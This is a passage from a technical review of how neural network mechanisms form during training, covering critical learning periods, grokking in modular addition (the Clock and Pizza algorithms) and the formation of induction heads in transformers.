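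They trained some classifiers on photographs with a small box whose position indicated the class, and others on the same photographs without boxes. The classifiers trained with boxes relied on them. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers reordered the neurons. They also proved the conjecture for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

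The converse is false, so the absence of a barrier between two checkpoints doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same. In a linear regression with several solutions, for example, every mixture of two solutions is also a solution, even if the two rely on different inputs. The definition also concerns only what affects the output, so two networks with the same sensitivities count as similar however much their circuits differ.

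Lubana and colleagues used the idea to change what a network relies on. They took networks trained on data in which 60% of the images had the telltale box, then trained them further on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary further training left the network in the same region and still dependent on the box. Their method added two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier between the old and new weights, and the other trains the network to represent images similarly with or without the box.

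| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary further training | Accuracy with the new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box for the labelled class, but a picture of something else | 83.4% | 8.8% |

Accuracy on images without boxes would have shown almost none of the difference. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it also used images with boxes, but both of its added terms proved necessary.

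### Critical periods

Forks can differ in their data as well as their random choices. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated an early cataract by blurring a classifier's training images for a time. They shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again. They then always trained the classifier for another 160 epochs on clear images.

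If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be up to three times as high as normal. Blurring the images for just 40 epochs did the most damage when it started near epoch 30, while the network was still learning quickly, and little or none when it started later on. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate cannot fully explain it.

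The lasting harm also depended on how the data was damaged. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels for a while did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail is absent, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the predictions responded to small changes in each layer's weights. The middle layers mattered most with clear images, while the last layer did with blurred ones. If the blur ended early, influence moved back to the middle layers, but if it ended late, influence hardly shifted. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a similar effect in networks with two inputs. Blurring one input early in training permanently reduced the network's use of it, even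 though both inputs worked well by the end and carried partly different information. The lasting damage was greater in deeper networks.

Early interference doesn't always have lasting effects. Ranadive and colleagues' network recovered from four epochs of suppressed selectivity, and the advantage that Chen and colleagues' model gained in the first 3,000 steps faded. To show a critical period, researchers therefore have to continue training after the intervention ends for long enough to see whether its effect lasts.

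### Changing the data

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed the training data to find out why some language models learn rules based on grammatical structure and others learn rules based on word order. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, which a model could do by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the main-auxiliary rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

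Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The researchers varied only a second task, in which the model repeated a statement. When the statements had no clause between the subject and its verb, none of the 50 seeds learned the main-verb rule. The same was true without the repetition task. When all the statements had a clause there, as in the second unicorn sentence, the models strongly favoured the main-verb rule. All the models were perfect on familiar kinds of question, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference.

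Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions swung up and down in many runs, and the runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0%. The outcome also depended on how many different syntax trees the statements with interrupting clauses had. With fewer than five, the models memorised the statements. With five to twenty, training was unstable, and with at least fifty, the models reliably learned the main-verb rule.

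Qin and colleagues controlled the data and used the same 50 seeds for each version, so this is strong evidence that the sentences caused the models to learn the rule. It does not show which internal structure implements the rule. The models' vocabulary had only 72 words, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold at larger scale or with many tasks at once.

### Internal signs of a rule

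Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for internal signs of which rule a model had learned. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, varying the number of layers and heads, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A model could get every training example right either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one too early.

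In some models, attention at the end of the string distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern only on familiar strings, and found that models with it were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The link held both among two-layer models and among three-layer models. They found a similar link in 79 models trained on the question task.

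They then ablated the patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Some heads always attended more to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and models with such heads became worse at following the rule after the ablation. A more common type of head favoured different positions depending on whether the end of the string broke the rule. Models with this type became better at following the rule after the ablation, so these heads worked against the rule even though they were a sign of it. In the question task, ablating the heads that were a sign of the rule changed almost nothing.

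The results also depended on the inputs. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Some one-layer models trained without weight decay answered unfamiliar strings according to the first bracket alone, although they were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, where that rule often fails. Other one-layer models behaved similarly for part of training and then stopped. Li and colleagues suspect that the behavior comes from a vestige, a mechanism that formed early and that later training overrode only on familiar inputs. They did not isolate the mechanism, so this remains a hypothesis.

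If it is right, researchers should test a suspected vestige on unusual inputs before calling it useless. The same caution may apply to class-selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2020 that encouraging selectivity made image classifiers more robust to deliberate attacks, while reducing it made them more robust to natural distortions.

Li and colleagues could establish these patterns because they had hundreds of models and knew the possible rules in advance. They expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and it is harder to list the rules a large language model might follow.

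### Newer interventions and their side effects

Researchers have recently begun to use training interventions to shape models as well as explain them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bruijns and colleagues that changed the order of tasks in an unbalanced training set. Task order affected the final circuits. Models trained on one task before the other developed separable circuits for the two, and the researchers could then train these models more precisely to refuse one of the tasks.

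Gradient routing controls where a network learns a concept more directly, by letting data about that concept update only certain weights. In 2025 another group pushed a model's activations along a direction associated with a trait, such as sycophancy, while fine-tuning it. The model then acquired less of the trait. As with Chen and colleagues' penalty, this result shows that the intervention works, but not that the direction contains only the trait.

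Data experiments at a realistic scale are rare because each condition requires a new training run. The main exceptions include work on filtering dangerous material out of training data, in which researchers have trained models with 6.9 billion parameters.

Like a penalty, a change to the training data can affect more than its target. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained. Checking only whether the model had forgotten the deleted records would have missed this. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's by a factor of about 7.5.

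## Grokking: from a finished circuit back to its formation

Researchers can measure how a mechanism forms much more precisely if they already know what the finished mechanism is. Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the most complete example of this. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, and learns to handle the new ones only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, where they trained networks on small datasets generated by a rule. Some of these networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had overfitted. They needed more training to generalise when the dataset was smaller.

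### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 70 is 120, so the answer is 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

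Nanda and colleagues worked out from the final weights how the network adds numbers modulo 113. For each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), it places the numbers around a circle, each k/113 of a turn after the last, and adds them by rotation. At frequency 14, ignoring whole turns, 50 is 22/113 of the way round and 70 is 76/113. Adding these rotations gives 98/113, the position of 7, which is 50 + 70 modulo 113.

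The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using the standard identities, with w = 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of a and b, and the attention heads and MLP multiply them. The output weights then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

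A single circle leaves very little margin. With frequency 14, the next number after 7 on the circle is 112, which scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five circles, because 7 has different neighbours on each. With equal weight for every frequency, the scores for 50 + 70 are:

| Frequency | Answer 7 | Answer 112 | Answer 104 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
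| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

### Ablating the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except these five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had been making the predictions slightly worse.

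The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons with a formula that used a single frequency for each neuron, and the loss rose by only 3%. By their account, the output weights use only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

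These experiments are entirely static, and few circuits in larger models have passed such demanding tests.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The same ablations work at earlier checkpoints, where they become progress measures. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to write the logits for all pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, then computed two losses:

- For restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the waves that the final circuit uses. A low restricted loss means that the circuit could already solve the task on its own.
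- For excluded loss, they removed only the circuit's waves and measured the loss on the training pairs. A low excluded loss means that the network can get those pairs right without the circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many waves, so removing a few should hardly affect them.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
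| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much, but the excluded loss rose, which means that the network was coming to rely on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorised. During cleanup, the network lost its memorised answers, and the sum of its squared weights dropped sharply. Four more networks, trained from different seeds, went through the same phases. All five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

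### Why test accuracy jumps

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so it can change suddenly even when the logits change gradually. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the circuit adds g to the logit of the right answer, while the memorising parts add m to the logit of a wrong one. As g rises from 1 to 4 in steps of 1 and m falls from 8 to 5, the network keeps giving the wrong answer. At the next step, g is 5 and m is 4, and the network gives the right answer.

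Test loss is a smoother metric than accuracy, but it also dropped suddenly, so researchers had to separate the circuit's contribution from everything else to see the gradual change. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies at earlier checkpoints, accuracy improved, so the network had already learned a general method while its other computations were still interfering with it. Cleanup, the removal of this interference, was still relatively fast, so training was not smooth throughout even by these measures.

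The delay also depends on training conditions. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs learned the same algorithm without delay. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. In the unregularised run that Nanda and colleagues show, the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network would replace a memorised solution that already works. Their explanation is that weight decay favours efficient circuits, meaning those that produce large logits from small weights. Training minimises

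prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn, the network memorises first and later shifts its weights to the general circuit.

Varma and colleagues showed in a simulation that these conditions are enough to produce grokking. They gave each circuit a strength equal to the product of two numbers, so a small starting value made learning slow, as in the two-layer linear network. The general circuit never took over when they made it less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned equally fast.

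A general circuit works for any number of examples, but a memorising circuit has to store each new one. Suppose that, for the same logits, the general circuit needs weights of size 30, while the memorising circuit needs 20 for 1,000 examples and 40 for 3,000. Weight decay then favours the memorising circuit on the smaller dataset and the general circuit on the larger one. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between.

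Varma and colleagues made four predictions from this theory and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, and a general one should not. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, and the results for both kinds of circuit matched the prediction.
- A network that has grokked should return to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of its data. They called this ungrokking. Test accuracy went from high to almost zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes.
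- The accuracy left after ungrokking should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, some networks might end with a mixture of both circuits and only middling accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so, including one that reached 83%.

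The two ungrokking results are the strongest support for the theory, because nobody had reported the behaviour before and the theory predicted what it would depend on. Semi-grokking is weaker support, since the theory allowed for it but did not require it. Ungrokking also bears on whether a circuit found in a finished model will persist, because the weights held a perfect general solution that disappeared when the researchers removed enough of the data.

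*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which studies many seeds of a 12,000-parameter model, also finds that training has to cover a minimum share of the data, and links this threshold to the critical dataset size.

The theory's main gap is that it does not explain grokking without weight decay, which other researchers have seen. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. They also do not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

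Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay without referring to circuits. As the size of the weights increases, the training loss typically falls and stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises again. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink enough for it to generalise. Liu and colleagues used this to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data. Varma and colleagues reply that large starting weights are one way to delay the general solution, but that something else causes the delay in tasks like modular addition.

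In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression and Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neural circuits. They suggest it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. This fits the idea of efficiency, but it means delayed generalisation is not by itself evidence of competing circuits.

### Clocks and pizzas

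Modular addition also has more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle and finds the answer from the direction of the midpoint. For one frequency, the scores are:

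Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks that use the Pizza compensate by combining several circles. In one of these networks, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

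To find out what determines the algorithm, the researchers trained networks that mixed ordinary attention with attention that treats all positions alike. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and in wider networks this change happened at a higher share. Because the researchers controlled both the attention and the width, this is good evidence that the architecture influences which algorithm a network learns. But many networks with perfect accuracy didn't fit either description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

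McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers satisfy each condition alone. McCracken and colleagues say that each frequency similarly favours a group of nearby candidates. In the example above, frequency 14 barely separates 7 from 112 and 104, but frequency 35 rules out 112 and frequency 52 rules out 104. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

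Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared algorithm explains why such different networks use a handful of frequencies. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires distinguishing Clock from Pizza, since only the Pizza's errors depend on the difference between the two numbers. Both algorithms depend on the key frequencies, so excluded loss should change as either one forms, but it would not show which.

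### Delayed generalisation in language models

A language model is usually trained on most of its text only once, so there is no clear point at which it has memorised a training set. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a comparable delay in grammar. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". They divided the pairs by whether the phrase that shows the error, or its correct version, appeared word for word in the training text.

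In the 60-million-parameter models, pairs with a phrase from the training text generally reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before pairs without one. For five kinds of grammatical test, this gap was larger than when the pairs were split at random into groups of the same sizes, in at least two seeds each. A continuous score generally improved over the same period, so the transition was not an artifact of the 80% threshold.

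However, the researchers dropped a sixth test that showed no gap. Phrases that occur in the training text may contain more familiar words, which would make them easier whether or not the model had memorised them. Random divisions do not control for that. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had learned to handle it. The study therefore shows a delay, but not that a general mechanism replaced a memorising one. Attention to the relevant earlier word increased in a few heads, but nobody has identified a circuit that could be used to build a restricted loss.

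In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used a measure that does not require a known circuit. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stable. After that point, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike, even though the loss on those texts barely changed. Across checkpoints, this similarity had a correlation of at least 0.92 with accuracy on four groups of benchmarks.

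These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the benchmark scores came from models after additional fine-tuning, so pretraining alone may not explain the delay. The method also depends on the finished model, because the test for stable loss compares each checkpoint with the last one.

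### Dependence on the finished circuit

Restricted loss depends even more on the finished network. Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from their finished network, but networks trained from other seeds used different sets of three or four, so a run has to finish before anyone can choose the frequencies for its restricted loss. They also computed a more general excluded loss by removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the highest result, which gave similar curves. This version does not require a run's final frequencies, but they knew to remove frequencies only because they had already analysed a finished network.

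These losses can miss a mechanism that later vanished, as can the measurements that Tigges and colleagues based on the final John and Mary circuit. Zhong and colleagues found a possible example in their Pizza network. Its embeddings contained three main circles and three extra ones, which placed numbers from opposite sides of a main circle close together. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early to compensate for the Pizza's weakness, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. If so, restricted loss would discard the extra circles' contribution even at checkpoints where the network relied on them, and excluded loss would count it together with memorisation. The conjecture is still untested, and testing it would require ablating the extra circles at earlier checkpoints.

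The finished circuit also does not explain why training found it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add with sines and cosines does not mean that gradient descent must discover this method, and uses the statistics of the training data to look for the reason it does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses theory and experiments to explain how the frequencies form and compete, and describes grokking in three stages. Both papers start from a task whose solution researchers already know. For most abilities of language models, researchers would first have to find the circuit.

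## Induction heads: one mechanism under every kind of study

The induction circuit is one of the few mechanisms in language models that researchers understand almost as well as modular addition. They have studied it in finished models and across checkpoints, and have changed architectures, data and even activations during training to see how it forms. The results have repeatedly changed their view of what the circuit is for.

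### A circuit in two layers

Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. A model that makes use of the repetition should predict C next. The induction circuit does this in two steps:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C then also carries the information that B came before it.
2. At the final B, an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that follows an earlier B. It attends to C and raises C's logit.

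The rule works for any tokens, so it is not a stored table of common phrases. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore test for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

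A standard transformer needs two layers for this. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. For the query from the final B to match the key at C, that key has to contain information about the token before C, and only an earlier layer can supply it.

### A sudden change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more text to draw on. Their measure was

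score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

so a more negative score is better. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on average. The gap then stayed at about that size, and it was similar in small and large models.

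Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Tigges and colleagues later found that induction heads appeared at about the same time in Pythia.

The models' predictions also changed as expected from the circuit. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

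The two developments are probably connected, given their timing, but the timing doesn't show that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may first learn to combine its layers at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model. Even if induction heads account for most in-context learning at the transition, other mechanisms could take over later without changing the score.

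Ablation gave causal evidence about finished models, but only small ones. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing the heads also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues could not be sure the heads were responsible for most of it, because attention and MLPs may work together. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning there rested on correlation and analogy.

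Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test on random tokens and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in translations between English, French and German. Another placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type when given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they cannot show how wide it is.

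### Smeared keys

To test whether the circuit's formation causes the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In each head, they mixed every key with the one before it:

new key_j = σ(α) key_j + (1 − σ(α)) key_(j−1)

The head learns the number α, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is 0.1, 90% of the key at C comes from B, so a head whose query matches B can attend to C without a previous-token head.

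With these smeared keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. These results are evidence about how the circuit forms. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating heads in a final model cannot provide such evidence.

However, the intervention is not specific to induction, because a smeared key helps with any computation that depends on the previous token. A model might also use it in other ways. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but accept that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

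### Redundant heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a labelling task, a setup small enough to control completely. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another image from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to read the answer from the context.

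At first the network learned only to choose between the two labels present, which gave 50% accuracy. The loss plateaued for a while, then dropped suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour by the end.

Singh and colleagues found that removing any one head except the strongest barely changed the accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point. When they instead kept only one second-layer head, the network reached about 98% accuracy with the strongest and also did well with several of the others. The heads contributed additively, and the weaker ones together could replace the strongest, which is why removing it had so little effect.

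Both experiments use the finished network, so better static analysis can correct this mistake. To find out whether the network needed several heads to learn, Singh and colleagues had to run new training. They trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start, and repeated this for each of the eight. The network learned the task with any one head, but more slowly than with all eight, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

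Heads that can replace one another on such a simple task may still behave differently on ordinary text. In a small language model, refined LLC measurements indicated that one of two induction heads specializes in code.

### Clamping activations during training

The network's sudden improvement was harder to explain. Singh and colleagues investigated it by clamping, or fixing chosen activations at particular values throughout training. This let them give the network a finished version of one part of the circuit and watch it learn the rest. They kept only the strongest second-layer head active, since the loss still dropped suddenly without the others.

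| Parts the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | Course of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Everything | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer's work and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
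| The first layer's work and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact: one passes on information about the previous token, another matches the query to the right position, and the third copies the label found there to the output. Each is of little use without the others, as was true of the two layers of the linear network.

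A version with three numbers shows the effect. Suppose a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts, and training ends when their product is 1. Gradient descent on the squared error increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, the initial rate is about 0.01. Clamping b and c at 1 raises the initial rate to 0.9, and a approaches its final value along a smooth curve with no plateau.

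In describing this study, Barez and colleagues instead attribute the sudden change to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. But this does not explain why the loss also drops suddenly in a network with one second-layer head, so the interaction between subcircuits is the better explanation.

Changing the data further supported the division into subcircuits. With more image classes, the sudden drop came later, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn but copying had not. With more labels, the drop also came later, but this time copying was slower to learn. The overall loss curve shows a delay in both cases but not the different causes. These results come from a tiny network on an artificial task, though, and ordinary text may make other parts of the circuit hard to learn.

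### The effect of data and starting weights

Several 2026 studies examine what causes the circuit to form in language models. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to choose which tokens to weight more or less heavily when training a 3-million-parameter model. Across four seeds, giving less weight to the tokens associated with induction almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Giving these tokens more weight made the heads form earlier and match prefixes more strongly.

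*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates which training samples most influenced the heads and finds them spread evenly over the run, even though the heads form suddenly. In one test, the researchers replaced influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential samples from earlier or later. The replacements worked better than random samples, whichever period they came from. Induction continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. This fits an explanation based on interacting subcircuits, in which a long period of slow progress can end in a rapid change without any special batch of data.

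Which heads become induction heads depends largely on the starting weights. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), researchers started some training runs from the body of a "donor" model already trained on other data. Without a donor, twelve different heads became induction heads across three runs, with no overlap between runs. With a donor trained on English, only four heads did, three of them in every run.

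The English donor also gave its model an early advantage. That model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to about 30% better than the ordinary model's while it alone had induction heads. Most of the advantage disappeared as the ordinary model formed induction heads too. But a donor trained on sequences of brackets gave its model an advantage of about 15% before any of the models had induction heads, so something else must also carry over.

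Researchers can multiply induction heads by copying layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows 3-billion-parameter models through training. In a model that grew deeper during training, most of the strongest induction heads at the end were copies of early ones that had then trained further.

### In-context learning that fades

Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning stayed at about the same level once it appeared. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that it can also disappear. In their labelling task, each class of image always had the same label, so the network could either read the answer from the labelled images in the context or memorise each class's label.

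To find out which it did, they tested it on sequences where the usual labels had been replaced by 0 and 1, so memorised labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it saw no decline. The new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

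The fading occurred in networks of various depths and with inputs made from a language model's token vectors. More classes slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, at least when the penalty was not too strong. The theory of circuit efficiency would predict both effects. Singh and colleagues describe the fading as roughly the opposite of grokking, since a general solution gives way to a more specific one.

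### Competition and cooperation

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer network trained on a version of this task. The network ended up relying on both memory and context. If a character always had the label 24 in training, the finished network answered 24 only when that label was somewhere in the context, but it no longer mattered which image the label was next to. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

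To see which layer caused the change, they combined weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, those that had originally learned in context still did. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint in all later ones, the network's behaviour hardly changed from then on. The second-layer induction heads had therefore stayed much the same, and the change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token came to attend to their own position.

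The two strategies compete for the first layer, but they share the second, so each can also help the other. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, and its learning stalled on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer from a network that was using the other strategy at the end of training, it learned quickly.

That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once learned in context. The researchers therefore took second layers from a run whose data made in-context learning impossible. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, while earlier and later ones did not. In-context learning never appeared if the memory-based strategy had fully formed before the network was trained on data that allowed both strategies.

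They used these results to build a simple mathematical model, which suggested that in-context learning would last if it worked as well as the competing strategy. One disadvantage of in-context learning was that it had to match two different images of the same character. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a larger 12-layer network either. These experiments show that an induction head can acquire a new role without changing much itself, but because the tasks are artificial, they don't show how often this happens in language models.

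### Function vector heads

In-context learning often means few-shot learning rather than a falling loss over a long text. In a few-shot prompt, a model sees several examples of a task and has to do the next one, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The model cannot produce "Cairo" by literal copying, because the word is not in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies heads whose output represents the task itself. Researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert that average into a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers:

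score = probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it

Heads with high scores are called function vector heads. Some of these heads also pass the test for induction heads. Others attend to the example answers in much the same way but do not match prefixes in random repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. However, function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

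This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing induction heads did reduce few-shot accuracy, but much of the effect came from heads that did both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it substantially. On the loss-based score of Olsson and colleagues, which measures a different ability from few-shot accuracy, removing induction heads generally mattered more in the larger models.

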